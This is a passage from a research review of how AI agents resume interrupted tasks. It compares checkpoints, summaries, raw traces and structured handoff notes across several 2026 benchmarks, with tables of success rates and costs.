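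Zhang and Liu compared two rules for choosing a checkpoint to see whether ordinary tests would detect a bad choice. One rule resumed from the newest checkpoint, and the other from the newest checkpoint with a recorded approval. In four scripted cases and 20 with documents written by a model, the first rule always chose the excluded version and the second never did. The researchers designed the cases to have this outcome, so the more important result is that all 24 runs under the first rule restored their checkpoint exactly and produced a valid document, which means a test of the final result would have passed them all.

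A successor that builds on a rejected version keeps any faults that the final check doesn't cover, and real work often has such faults. In these tasks, the fault was a missing phrase or heading, which a later repair restored and a simple text check could confirm.

Zhang and Liu also separate the choice of version from permission to act on it. Checkpoint A may be sound while an outside request, such as the payment, is still unconfirmed, and the right decision may then be to stop and ask. They keep the log of attempted actions outside the state that a rollback restores, so going back to A doesn't erase the record that a request went out. A progress file stored in the workspace lacks this protection because the rollback reverts it too.

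### One wrong record

A record can also become false without a crash, because the world can change after the agent writes it. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stored note that a repository branch is unprotected. The project later protects the branch and prohibits forced pushes to it. An agent that trusts the note still proposes a forced push, which would replace the branch's history.

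One study measured the damage on 150 coding cases by changing a single stored record and leaving everything else the same. An action counted as unsafe if it broke one of the case's safety constraints.

| Target record | Correct and safe outcomes | Cases with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |

A missing record hindered task completion almost as much as a wrong one, but agents with a wrong record were far more likely to do something harmful. When the record was missing, agents usually failed by not completing the task. This gives handoff designers a reason to leave out doubtful claims, or at least to mark them as doubtful.

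StateWise looks for the fault before the agent acts. It removes or changes each relevant record and has the model plan again. If the planned action changes, the decision depended on that record, and StateWise checks whether the record is still true. It inspects the environment for facts that a program can observe, and asks the developer about preferences and intentions. If the record is wrong, StateWise corrects it, keeps the old value with the evidence against it, and has the agent plan again. Agents that started from the wrong record and used StateWise reached the correct outcome 93.3% of the time and took no unsafe action. This is higher than the plain agent's score with a correct record, so the extra checks and questions must also help in ways other than correcting that record.

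A general instruction to look before acting was much less effective than StateWise. In a separate comparison, Peng and colleagues prompted agents to inspect the workspace and refresh their information. The agents did so in 105 of 150 cases, but only 42.0% of outcomes were correct, compared with 88.7% with StateWise.

The corrections also lasted through resets. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers cleared the conversation and workspace between tasks and kept only the stored records, so a correction could reach later tasks only through the store. StateWise could repair the wrong record during the first task. On the three later tasks, agents with StateWise succeeded 92.7% of the time, about the same as agents that had the correct record from the start (91.7%), while agents left with the wrong record succeeded 1.0% of the time. The repaired record was retrieved in later contexts 97.9%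 of the time.

This is strong evidence that a single corrected fact can persist after the context in which it was corrected is gone. However, each case had only one faulty record, and simulated developers answered the questions. Real stores may contain several outdated records that support one another, and real developers may reply slowly or be wrong.

### Checking the real calendar

An agent's own account of its work can be wrong in the same way as an old note. *StateAct* uses a separate model to check the work at the end of each task. This model receives only the original instruction and access to the machine, not the first agent's plan or its reasons for thinking the job is finished.

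In one calendar task, the check opened the calendar program's own data and found 8 of 14 events. A file in the Downloads folder contained all 14, so an agent that looked there could reasonably have reported success. The check therefore has to examine the place where the task requires the result to be. If a handoff note lists the import as done, a successor agent could run the same check before resuming.

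Such a check is much better at finding missing work than incorrect work. It passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. This kind of check could have caught only 14 of the system's failures, such as a file in the wrong place. Most of the others contained wrong values or came from misreading the instructions, and a checker that reads the same source the same way arrives at the same wrong answer.

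## Experiments that delete the history and keep the environment

Researchers can test how much of a task survives in the environment by stopping an agent partway, deleting its history and seeing whether the agent can finish with a fresh context. Chen and colleagues did this as part of *CompAct-Bench*, which they built mainly to compare how well different models summarise an agent's history.

### How CompAct-Bench interrupts a run

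Of the benchmark's 200 tasks, 79 are hard questions that the agent answers by searching the web, 96 are bug reports from real software projects, and 25 are workplace tasks from an internal collection. Claude Opus 4.8 was the agent for the search and coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 Codex for the workplace tasks. The researchers ran the agent three times on each candidate task and kept only the tasks it solved every time. They also dropped runs of fewer than eight rounds. For each remaining task, they chose one run as the reference.

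They then cut each reference run at a single point, 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. A second model summarised everything before the cut to about 10% of its length in characters, while the original instructions stayed word for word. A longer summary would have had an unfair advantage, so the software repeatedly prompted the model to trim or extend its draft to bring it within 3% of the target length. About 87% of the summaries reached that range.

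The agent resumed with the instructions, the summary and the environment as it stood at the cut. If the reference run took $T$ actions and the cut came after action $b$, the new run could take at most $T - b$ actions. It counted as a success only if it finished within that limit and the result was correct. The agent, files and limit were the same for every summarising model.

The agent completed 56.7% of tasks on average across twelve summarising models. Summaries by Claude Opus 5 gave the best result, 68.5%, and those by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro gave the worst, 46.0%. The summaries may not account for the whole loss, even though the agent had solved every one of these tasks three times without interruption.

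However, the action limit could account for much of it. Even an agent that resumed with its full history would still need more actions in some runs than in others. If the researchers chose the reference run without regard to length, a new run would be longer than the reference up to half the time and would fail for that reason alone. The study can't separate this effect from the loss of information because it has no full-history condition under the same limit. In each type of task, more than 90% of the failed runs used up their actions. The scores are therefore better for comparing conditions with the same limit than for estimating the total damage from a summary.

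Each score should average three continuations from the same summary, so many should include a third or two-thirds of a task. But for eleven of the twelve models, every score for a given task type and cut corresponds to a whole number of tasks. Either the three continuations almost always agreed, or the scores come from fewer runs than the paper describes.

### What the saved repository is worth

In the most informative test, the researchers deleted the history and gave the agent no summary. For coding tasks, the agent received only the original instructions and started from either the repository as it stood at the cut or the unmodified repository. The researchers recreated the saved repository by replaying the reference run's commands in a fresh environment, without showing the agent the commands or their output. The agent was limited to $T - b$ actions in both conditions.

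| Task and starting point | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: original repository, no history | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Coding: saved repository, no history | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding: saved repository and summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Search: no history | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search: summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |

When agents had no history, starting from the saved repository instead of the original one raised the share of tasks they solved by 18.2, 22.6 and 56.3 percentage points at the three cuts. Only the files differed, so the gap measures how much the earlier run's changes help an agent that doesn't know how they were made. At the last cut, agents solved 23 of 32 tasks from the saved repository and 5 of 32 from the original.

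The gap widens mainly because agents did worse from the original repository, where they had to complete the whole task with a quarter of the actions. Their score from the saved repository rose only from 66.7% to 71.9%. The gap therefore measures how much work agents don't have to repeat under an action limit, more than what a successor can learn from the files. Without the limit, agents starting from the original repository would probably solve nearly all these tasks, as they had before, and the gap would almost disappear.

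The three cuts also use different sets of 33, 31 and 32 coding tasks, so small differences in their results, such as the dip to 58.1%, may come from the choice of tasks.

### Why search and coding move in opposite directions

With summaries, search accuracy fell from 52.9% at the first cut to 34.6% at the last, while coding accuracy rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. The history before the cut grew in both cases, from about 8,200 to 29,300 tokens in search and from 2,300 to 5,500 in coding, so its length cannot explain the opposite trends.

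Chen and colleagues explain these results by where each agent's progress accumulates. A search agent's progress builds up in its context, so a later reset removes more of it, while a coding agent has saved more of its work in the repository by then. The reference run had edited a file in 30% of coding tasks by the first cut and in 88% by the last. At the late cuts, many tasks needed very little more work, since 41% of the successful runs finished within two actions.

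Agents with summaries solved 86.9% of the coding tasks that already had an edit at the cut and 53.0% of those that didn't. The edit may not have caused the difference, because an agent may edit sooner when a bug is easy. The runs without history are better evidence. At the last cut, agents with no history solved 71.9% of coding tasks but only 7.4% of search tasks.

In search, later summaries were about as useful as earlier ones, adding 26.0, 27.2 and 27.2 points at the three cuts. Accuracy fell at later cuts by about the same amount with and without a summary, probably because agents had fewer actions left to recover what was missing. Chen and colleagues argue that the action budget alone cannot explain the failures, since agents did not do reliably better on search tasks with more actions left at a given cut. But with only 26 or 27 tasks at each cut, their test could easily miss a moderate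 effect.

In coding, the summary did not help at the first cut. Accuracy was 64.0% with a summary and 66.7% without one, a difference of less than one task out of 33. That difference is too small to show that summaries do harm, and summaries from four of the twelve models did better than no history. At that stage the agent had mostly read code, and it still had three quarters of its actions left, so it could read the code again. The summaries were also short, about 230 tokens on average.

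At the later cuts, summaries added 14.6 and 14.2 points in coding. By then the history held more decisions and next steps that the files did not show. Some of this gain may come simply from a notice that the files already contained earlier work, which the harness gave only to agents with a summary. Agents without one received only the original task and could have mistaken the earlier edits for old code.

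Other experiments support the explanation based on storage. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), removing all of an agent's earlier reasoning from its context lowered its score from 0.872 to 0.675, but keeping only the latest reasoning left the score unchanged. In another test, the researchers hid an error message the agent had already seen. The agent ran a command again and got the same error, whereas an agent that could still see the message went straight to editing the code.

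Mehta and Datta, cited in *When the harness decides success* (2026), included the full-history condition missing from *CompAct-Bench*. They tested agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Deleting earlier history lowered success from 56.7% to 22.0%, and keeping only the agent's plan did not restore the full-history success rate. The environment kept the agent's finished work, since objects stayed where the agent had put them. But a drawer it had searched without success looked like any other closed drawer, which may be why the loss was so large.

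### Short histories and severe compression

The full coding runs in *CompAct-Bench* average only 8,800 tokens, so they would fit easily in a current model's context window and a real harness would not need to compact them. These results do not show whether a repository would be equally helpful in longer projects, which contain more finished work but also more decisions that a successor could lose.

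The choice of tasks may also make history seem less useful relative to files. An agent that fixes a bug three times out of three probably abandons few approaches along the way, and a successor that knows nothing about them can solve it again. A record of failed approaches might be more useful on harder tasks.

Compression to 10% is a severe test, and the researchers did not run agents on longer summaries. They chose 10% partly because the models had trouble hitting higher targets. When asked to keep 80% of a history, one model typically kept only 51%. The wording of the summarising prompt may also matter. The researchers asked for important facts, decisions and tool results, with a focus on tool calls and their output, but did not specifically ask for rejected options. A handoff note of the same length with a field for rejected options might do better.

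### Repeating work after an omission

To see how summaries lead to failure, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol list what a successor would need from each history, about 28 items per task, and check the summary against that list. The model then assessed the agent's later behaviour without seeing the summary. On average, the summaries preserved 69% of the items, omitted 25% and distorted about 6%.

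Failed runs repeated completed work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary omitted an important fact, and 13.8 points more often when it misreported the state of the work. These figures rely on labels assigned by a model. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand but do not report how often they agreed with the model.

Agents also often repeat work without a reset, so lost history cannot explain all repeated work. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) cites a study by Bouzenia and Pradel of 120 runs by three coding agents that found the same sequences of actions recurring within single runs. In *CompAct-Bench*, 54.8% of failed continuations repeated completed work, but there is no comparable rate for uninterrupted runs.

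In one coding task, an agent could run out of actions while recovering a detail that its summary had left out. The algebra library SymPy was losing a factor from an expression in two variables because one of its functions considered only the first variable. Before the cut, the agent had found the cause and an existing helper function that could handle any variable. It had eight actions left. All twelve summaries explained the cause, but four left out the helper, and the runs that followed those four all failed. In one of them, the agent spent several actions finding and reading the helper again and changed only an import line. When the summary named the helper, four of the eight runs succeeded. Because the agent had not edited the repository before the cut, it depended on its history as much as a search agent does.

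A summary can also keep a fact and lose the decision based on it. In one search task, the agent had to find a medical article with seven authors. It found a promising article, noticed that it had eight authors and moved on to look for another. All twelve summaries mentioned the mismatch, but they treated it differently:

| How the summary treated the article | Summaries | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
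| Rejected it | 3 | All led to the right answer, after 4, 28 and 36 actions |
| Listed the mismatch without asking for another check | 1 | Led to the right answer after 6 actions |
| Left the question open | 8 | Three led to the right answer after 22 to 36 actions; five used all 39 |

Several agents went back to the rejected article to check its authors or credentials. Counting preserved facts would not have revealed the difference between these summaries, because they all included the number of authors.

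This example clearly shows how a successor can reopen a rejected option, but Chen and colleagues chose it to illustrate the problem. They found that a summary had dropped or reopened an explicitly settled question in only 3.6% of the runs that ran out of actions, and in none of the other failures. However, the agents often didn't write down their reasons, and decisions that never appeared in the history could not be counted.

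### Stopping early on a tentative finding

A summary can also make an agent stop too soon by presenting a possibility as a conclusion. One search question asked for the name of a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a school with a Latin name. Just before the cut, the agent found Emmanuel College in Australia, formed by such a merger in 1991. But Emmanuel is a Hebrew name, and the reference run kept searching. It eventually found Veritas College in South Africa and gave the right answer.

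One summary listed Emmanuel College under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent submitted the wrong girls' school after two actions. Other summaries included the fact that the name was Hebrew. Agents given those summaries searched for longer, but several settled on a college formed from three schools instead of two. Summaries from ten of the twelve models led to wrong answers. The summaries from the other two models listed several leads without settling on one, and the agents given them answered correctly, although one did so by finding a web page that reproduced the benchmark question.

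The broader evidence for this effect is weaker than the example suggests. A summary had turned an open possibility into a conclusion in 56.7% of early failures, compared with 46.0% of runs that ran out of actions. But based on the published rates, only about 70 of roughly 1,000 failed cases were early failures, and about 20 of those came from two tasks, so the difference could be chance.

The school question is one of those two tasks. In the other, agents had 140 actions left, but with eleven of the twelve summaries they submitted a wrong answer, mostly after 29 to 70 actions. Chen and colleagues say the summaries did not carry over the reference run's practice of testing a plausible answer before accepting it. But the reference run made its decisive check more than 120 actions after the cut, so the history did not yet contain it. The wrong answers may instead reflect ordinary variation between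 runs.

Replacing an agent's history with a summary can sometimes help when the agent is stuck. One reference run had searched for 145 rounds without finding a good candidate. When agents continued from a summary instead, they found the right answer with summaries from eleven of the twelve models. They took a median of 14 actions, while the reference run took another 49 from the same point. The old history contained dozens of failed leads, and a shorter list may have made it easier to try something else.

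### Clearing the code environment and keeping the history

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the reverse by clearing an agent's code environment and leaving its conversation intact. This shows whether a written history can replace working state, but it isn't a context reset, because the agent can still read what happened.

The benchmark contains 68 data-analysis tasks, averaging 33 requests each. The agent writes Python code in a notebook that keeps its variables in memory between requests. Later requests may change an earlier definition, try a temporary alternative or return to a previous version. For example, a user might define active customers as those with at least 10 sessions, raise the threshold to 20, and later ask for a result under the original definition. The best of five models answered 48.45% of requests correctly on average, and accuracy fell by nearly 47 points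 between the first and last tenth of a task. Many later answers were wrong because the agent reused an incorrect result from an earlier step.

For the reset experiment, Xu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and cleared its variables and intermediate results once, at request 2, 4, 6 or 15. The agent could use the conversation to rebuild them. The researchers compared its accuracy on the remaining requests with that of a run without a reset on the same requests. They left out five tasks on which the uninterrupted run had answered at most one request correctly.

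The reset slightly improved accuracy on tasks where the uninterrupted run had scored below 70%, and substantially reduced it where the run had scored higher. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reset removed wrong variables from weak runs and useful ones from strong runs. If so, the agent could not reliably rebuild a good working state even from a full written history.

But the same pattern could appear even if the reset had no effect, because the researchers used each task's score in the uninterrupted run both to sort the tasks and as the baseline for measuring gains. A task that scored low partly through bad luck would tend to do better on a second attempt, and one that scored high through good luck would tend to do worse. A second uninterrupted run would help settle this, because the researchers could sort the tasks by one run and measure the effect of the reset against the other.

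## Experiments that vary the handoff note

*CompAct-Bench* showed that an agent with the saved files but no history can often finish a coding task. However, the agent may spend many steps recovering information its predecessor already had. Researchers can measure these extra steps by resuming the same interrupted task several times and changing only what the successor can read about the earlier work.

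### Four ways to hand over the same repository

KC and Budathoki used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests that check each repair. Qwen3.6-27B began every task. The researchers interrupted it after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result following that edit, and after its first edit following a failed test. All 75 runs reached the first two events, but only 31 reached the third, which gave 181 interruption points.

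At each point, a successor resumed from identical files. In the "repository only" condition, it received only the original task. In the second condition, it also received the raw trace, a log of every command, output and edit so far. In the third, it received a free-prose summary, and in the fourth, a structured note with 14 fixed fields. Software filled seven of the fields, including the changed files and the latest test command, from the run's records. A model filled the other seven, including the work completed, the remaining uncertainty and a recommended next action.

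Every successor knew that another agent had worked on the task, and each was instructed to check any notes against the files. This makes the comparison fairer than the one in *CompAct-Bench*, where only agents with a summary received such a notice.

The successors were Qwen itself, Google's Gemma 4 and Mistral's Devstral Small 2. An "agent event" in the table is one action by the model or one result from a tool. Prompt tokens are all the text the model read during the run, with repeated text counted again at each call.

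| Successor | What it received | Tasks solved | Median agent events | Prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Repository only | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63M |
| Qwen | Raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 0.81M |
| Qwen | Summary | 51.4% | 53 | 0.60M |
| Qwen | Structured note | 50.8% | 55 | 0.66M |
| Gemma | Repository only | 42.5% | 49 | 0.74M |
| Gemma | Raw trace | 49.2% | 21 | 0.30M |
| Gemma | Summary | 44.2% | 33 | 0.32M |
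| Gemma | Structured note | 43.6% | 39 | 0.32M |
| Devstral | Repository only | 34.3% | 175 | 3.94M |
| Devstral | Raw trace | 49.2% | 73 | 1.66M |
| Devstral | Summary | 43.6% | 123 | 2.30M |
| Devstral | Structured note | 44.8% | 125 | 2.30M |

Giving the successor information about the earlier work cut median events by 20 to 59% and prompt tokens by 42 to 63%. The raw trace reduced events the most for all three successors, even though it made the first prompt about nine times as long as either note did. A successor that could read what had happened took fewer steps to explore, so it sent fewer prompts.

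The savings look smaller when each run is paired with the repository-only run from the same point. For Gemma with structured notes, median events fell by 20%, but the 95% interval for the paired reduction runs from 1% to 18%. In all nine comparisons, the paired interval lies below the reduction in the medians. The token counts also exclude the tokens used to write the notes. This probably matters little, since a typical trace is about 20,000 tokens long and the notes saved hundreds of thousands of tokens.

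The effect on solved tasks was less consistent. The raw trace raised the solved rate by 6.1 points for Qwen, 6.6 for Gemma and 14.9 for Devstral. Both kinds of note raised Devstral's rate by about 10 points, but their gains for Qwen and Gemma were small enough to be due to chance.

Much of Devstral's gain came from preserving repairs that were already finished. In 61 of the 181 cases, the code already passed the official tests at the interruption. Devstral broke 14 of these repairs when given only the repository, but one when given a summary. This difference accounts for 13 of the 17 additional tasks it solved with summaries. In the 110 cases where the repair was still incomplete, the two kinds of note changed the solved rate by −1.8 to +7.3 points across the three successors.

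The structured note had a field labelling the state of the repository, for instance as unresolved. KC and Budathoki say the label came from metadata and logs, but they use the same labels to sort cases by official test results. If those results reached the note, the successor had information that no real predecessor could provide. There is no clear sign that this information helped, since Devstral preserved more finished repairs with summaries than with structured notes.

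### After a failed test and a first repair

Successors with only the repository worked hardest when the interruption came after a failed test and a first attempt to fix the failure.

| Interruption point | Qwen: median events | Gemma: median events | Devstral: median events |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first edit | 101 | 49 | 169 |
| After the first test result | 93 | 43 | 171 |
| After the first edit following a failed test | 122 | 63 | 191 |

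By the third point, the predecessor has changed the code, run a test, seen it fail and changed the code again. As in the billing example, the files show the edits but not the reasons for them. The second edit is also untested, so the successor must find a suitable test and run it. The successor has less to reconstruct after a first edit, because the predecessor has not yet learned anything from a failure.

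This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differ. The last row includes only the 31 tasks on which Qwen had failed a test, and these are probably harder. With only the repository, Qwen solved 35.5% of them, compared with 49.3% of the tasks interrupted after a first edit. Harder tasks would take more steps even without a handoff. The paper doesn't report how many events successors used with notes at each interruption point, so it can't show that notes saved more work after a failed test.

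The solved rates at the third point give mixed support. The raw trace raised Qwen's rate by 12.9 percentage points and Devstral's by 19.4. But Gemma solved two fewer of the 31 tasks with a summary than without one, and a structured note did not change its total.

Individual cases show what each format can lose. On one bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool, Qwen succeeded only with the structured note, which recorded the fault, the relevant test and a doubt about the partial fix. On another Sphinx bug, it succeeded only with the raw trace. On a bug in pytest, a testing tool, Qwen succeeded with the summary and the raw trace but failed with the structured note, which left the test status unclear. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may explain some of the differences. The evidence for savings in effort is stronger, because median events fell by 43 to 59% when the researchers repeated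 40 of the Qwen handoffs three times each.

### A note with one fact missing

Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, tested whether an agent puts the right information in a note to its successor. They work for Corvic AI, which sells a harness with a shared task board. An agent waiting for a long job posts a note on the board and stops, and it can resume from that note hours later.

Their pilot simulated this with one small model. The agent moved 10, 50 or 200 database tables one at a time. Along the way it discovered a batch-size setting it had to keep using. It then started a long job and ended its turn. On resuming, it had to give the job's identifier, the number of tables already moved, the next table and the setting. A run succeeded only if all four answers were correct.

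| What the agent resumed from | 10 tables | 50 tables | 200 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Note with content of its own choice | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Note with a checklist of the four facts | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Vague or empty note | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The instructions for the free note told the agent that its reader would have no access to the conversation, but this general warning was not enough to make the agent include everything the reader needed. With 200 tables, 17 of the 19 failures had the correct identifier, next table and setting, and lacked only the number of tables moved. The agent had left that number out of its note, so the successor correctly left the answer blank.

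The checklist nearly guarantees a good result because it covers the same four facts as the questions. Someone designing a form for real work would have to predict the questions. The pilot also tested only what the agent could recall. In a real migration, a successor could presumably recover the missing number with an extra step, by counting the tables already in the new database. A fact that exists only in the history, such as the reason for the setting, could be lost permanently.

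The note shortened the resuming prompt but did not reduce total token use. With 200 tables, the resuming prompt took 639 tokens with the checklist note and 8,308 with the full history. The totals, including the tokens used to write the note, were 10,978 with the note and 9,401 without it. However, the successor in the pilot answered questions once and stopped. A working agent rereads its context at every step, so a shorter context should soon save more tokens than it took to write the note.

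A fixed field can also contain the wrong value. Hunt and colleagues examined 16 jobs that agents had delegated on one of Corvic's live boards. Three had failed, but the board listed all three as "done" because the software sets that status whenever a worker stops, even after an error. A successor that relied on the field would have skipped unfinished work.

### Six models continuing the same work

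In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same unfinished work. In 300 coding tasks, each model took over after another agent had taken ten steps and had to identify the lines of code relevant to a bug. The score, line-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the answer includes most of the relevant lines and few others.

The other 739 tasks are artificial. The successor continues a conversation, an order-service job or a report on coding work, and software checks its output against 8 to 17 yes-or-no criteria. One criterion is whether the successor avoids repeating an address change that its predecessor already made.

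Each successor received either the end of the transcript verbatim or a structured record of facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work. GPT-4.1 wrote the records, and the researchers matched the two texts in length. In the artificial tasks, they also tested the successors with the full history.

| Successor | Line-F1: recent / structured | Average criteria met: recent / structured / full | Tasks meeting all criteria: recent / structured / full |
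|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.075 / 0.229 | 89.7% / 92.8% / 94.5% | 44.7% / 52.1% / 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.121 / 0.263 | 87.2% / 91.1% / 92.8% | 41.1% / 50.2% / 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.033 / 0.189 | 85.3% / 89.5% / 92.7% | 35.0% / 47.2% / 55.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.089 / 0.250 | 86.7% / 89.8% / 92.4% | 36.7% / 47.2% / 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.147 / 0.261 | 78.0% / 85.8% / 90.7% | 30.7% / 42.9% / 53.9% |
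| Kimi K2 | 0.031 / 0.192 | 82.8% / 79.5% / 88.9% | 27.5% / 36.5% / 42.2% |

The structured record helped every model find relevant code. It kept 93.0% of the relevant file paths from the history, while the recent transcript kept 12.6%. The gain was largest when the predecessor had seen a relevant file early and then moved on to others.

The recent transcript is a weak baseline, though. In most of the artificial tasks, the structured record had a target length of 1,600 characters, so the transcript matched to it in length contained only the last few exchanges. The researchers had also dropped candidate tasks on which a short transcript worked too well. All six models did better with the full history than with the structured record, which suggests that the record's advantage over the recent transcript came from fitting old information into a small space.

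With the structured record, Kimi met every criterion on more tasks but met fewer criteria on average, so the choice of score matters. Its score rose by 6.1 points on conversations and fell by 9.4 points on order-service jobs. The gain in fully successful tasks also depends on the criteria. When Li and colleagues required the order status to match in one more field, the gain shrank slightly for GPT-5.4 and became a loss of 3.9 to 9.9 points for the other five models. Most of those losses could be due to chance, but the structured record no longer has a general advantage in fully successful tasks under the stricter criteria.

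For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tested a prose summary, which met 87.3% of criteria on average, less than either the structured record or the recent transcript. Part of the gap came from the set-up, because a length limit cut off 284 of the 739 summaries, and the writer of the structured record knew the required output fields for the coding reports. In the 429 tasks with neither problem, the structured record still scored 3.0 points higher than the summary (95% interval 2.1 to 4.0). This is the study's best evidence that organisation helps at equal length. But the record's headings, such as past actions and commitments, are close to what the criteria check, so a record designed for other purposes might have a smaller advantage.

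A successor may repeat finished work even when the record clearly states that it is done. In 19 order-service tasks, the structured record and the recent transcript both stated that the address change was complete. Across 114 runs with the structured record, two models repeated the change, both on the same task. No model did so with the recent transcript. Across all the order-service tasks, correct reports of completed actions rose from 77.3% with the transcript to 87.3% with the structured record, but compliance with the limit of one address change barely changed, from 95.5% to 95.3%. Compliance was already high, leaving little room for improvement, so the result does not show that records are useless for preventing repetition.

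### Stronger and weaker successors

The value of a predecessor's history also depends on which model wrote it and which one reads it. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models mid-task on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The first model in each pair is cheaper and weaker.

The successor always kept the edited files. It also had the full log, a prose summary by its predecessor, a prose summary it wrote itself from the log, or only a short message saying that another agent had worked on the task. The figures below are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged over seven switch points. The scores for a single model differ by direction because each column includes only tasks still unfinished at the switch.

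| Condition | Claude: weaker to stronger | GPT: weaker to stronger | Claude: stronger to weaker | GPT: stronger to weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model throughout | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Stronger model throughout | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |
| Switch with full log | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Switch with predecessor's summary | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Switch with successor's summary | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
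| Switch with files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

A stronger successor did best without its predecessor's history, while a weaker one did worst without it. To compare the pairs, Ganz and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the two models a handoff recovers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{R - R_{\text{weaker}}}{R_{\text{stronger}} - R_{\text{weaker}}}$$

Here $R$ is the share of tasks solved after the switch, and the other two values are the shares each model solves alone. When GPT-5.6 Sol took over from Luna, it recovered 36% of the gap with the full log and 84% with the files alone. When Luna took over from Sol, it recovered 79% with the full log and 53% with the files alone. The Claude pair showed a smaller reversal in the same direction. In all four columns, the difference between the two conditions is too large to attribute to the choice of tasks, although each task ran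 only once per condition.

One possible reason is that a strong model relies too much on a weak model's account. The step counts for the GPT pair fit this explanation. After the switch, Sol took about 7 steps with the full log and about 15 with only the files, compared with 17 when it worked from the start. Sol may have stopped investigating too early because of the log. The Claude pair shows no such difference, so this explanation may not apply to both pairs. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 that a different model had written the log raised its success rate by only about one point.

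A long log is also expensive to hand to a strong successor, which rereads it at every step at a higher price. When Opus took over from Haiku with the full log, a task cost \$1.61 on average. Abandoning Haiku's work and starting again with Opus cost \$0.90, including the money already spent on Haiku, and solved more tasks. A weaker successor needs more steps when the history is missing. With only the files, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as it did with its predecessor's summary, and Luna took twice as many.

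These results help explain why Devstral gained the most from the raw trace in KC and Budathoki's study. Devstral was the weakest successor model in the study when given only the repository, and the trace came from a model that did better under the same conditions.

A weak predecessor's log may not be a disadvantage in web research, where more of the progress exists only in the history. On 200 difficult search questions, Sol recovered 95.8% of the gap after taking over with Luna's full log. The researchers did not test summaries or an empty history on those questions, so it is unclear how much the log contributed.

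### Hiding finished work or hiding goals

A handoff note usually covers what the agent has done and what it still has to do. Lu, McAuley and Zhang (2026), in *Pack Light, CarryOn*, tested these parts separately. Their system, CarryOn, repeatedly replaces older history with two kinds of record. One lists reusable results, such as an edited document or saved exchange rates, with their location and the conditions for using them. The other lists goals, constraints and unfinished work. The agent also keeps its most recent interactions in full.

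The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent on 40 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long jobs on a desktop computer, and hid one kind of record at a time. The "partial score" gives credit for completing part of a task.

| What the agent could read | Calls to the agent | Cost per task | Partial score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of record | 282 | \$20.55 | 55.9% | 22.5% |
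| Goals and constraints only | 349 | \$25.14 | 44.6% | 25.0% |
| Reusable results only | 274 | \$18.33 | 44.0% | 17.5% |

When the note omitted the list of results, the agent made 23.8% more calls and the cost rose by 22.3%. Lu and colleagues explain that it had to recover or reproduce earlier work before it could continue. When the note omitted the goals and constraints, the agent made about as many calls as usual but completed less of each task. Extra calls and cost therefore measure only part of the harm from a poor note, because an agent that has lost a requirement may finish quickly without noticing. The figures for fully completed tasks are less informative, since a difference of 2.5 points is a single task.

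On the same 40 tasks, an agent with no extra compression scored 50.3%. It scored 44.9% with a generic prose summary, 50.9% with a summary organised around results and remaining work, and 55.9% with CarryOn's separate records. The organised summary was about a third longer than the generic one, which may partly explain its higher score.

That can't explain CarryOn's lead over the organised summary, because CarryOn retained about 10% less text. One difference is that the summary is rewritten in full each time and may drop something with each rewrite, while CarryOn changes only the affected records. CarryOn also checks some records against the files, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages. With only 40 tasks and no reported margin of error, the five-point difference could also be partly chance.

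### When a fixed form helps

Four of the five studies compare some kind of organised note with free prose, and all four allow a comparison with full or uncompressed history. In the fifth, Ganz and colleagues tested only prose summaries, so their results are relevant to choosing between a summary, a log and nothing.

| Study | Organised note compared with free prose | Organised note compared with full history |
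|---|---|---|
| KC and Budathoki | About equal: −0.6 to +1.2 points in tasks solved | 1.7 to 5.6 points fewer tasks solved |
| Hunt and colleagues | Equal with 10 tables; 20 successes against 1 with 200 | Equal with 200 tables |
| Li and colleagues | 3.0 points better in the fairest comparison | 1.7 to 9.5 points worse |
| Lu and colleagues | 6.0 points better for the organised summary | 0.6 points better for the organised summary; 5.6 for CarryOn |

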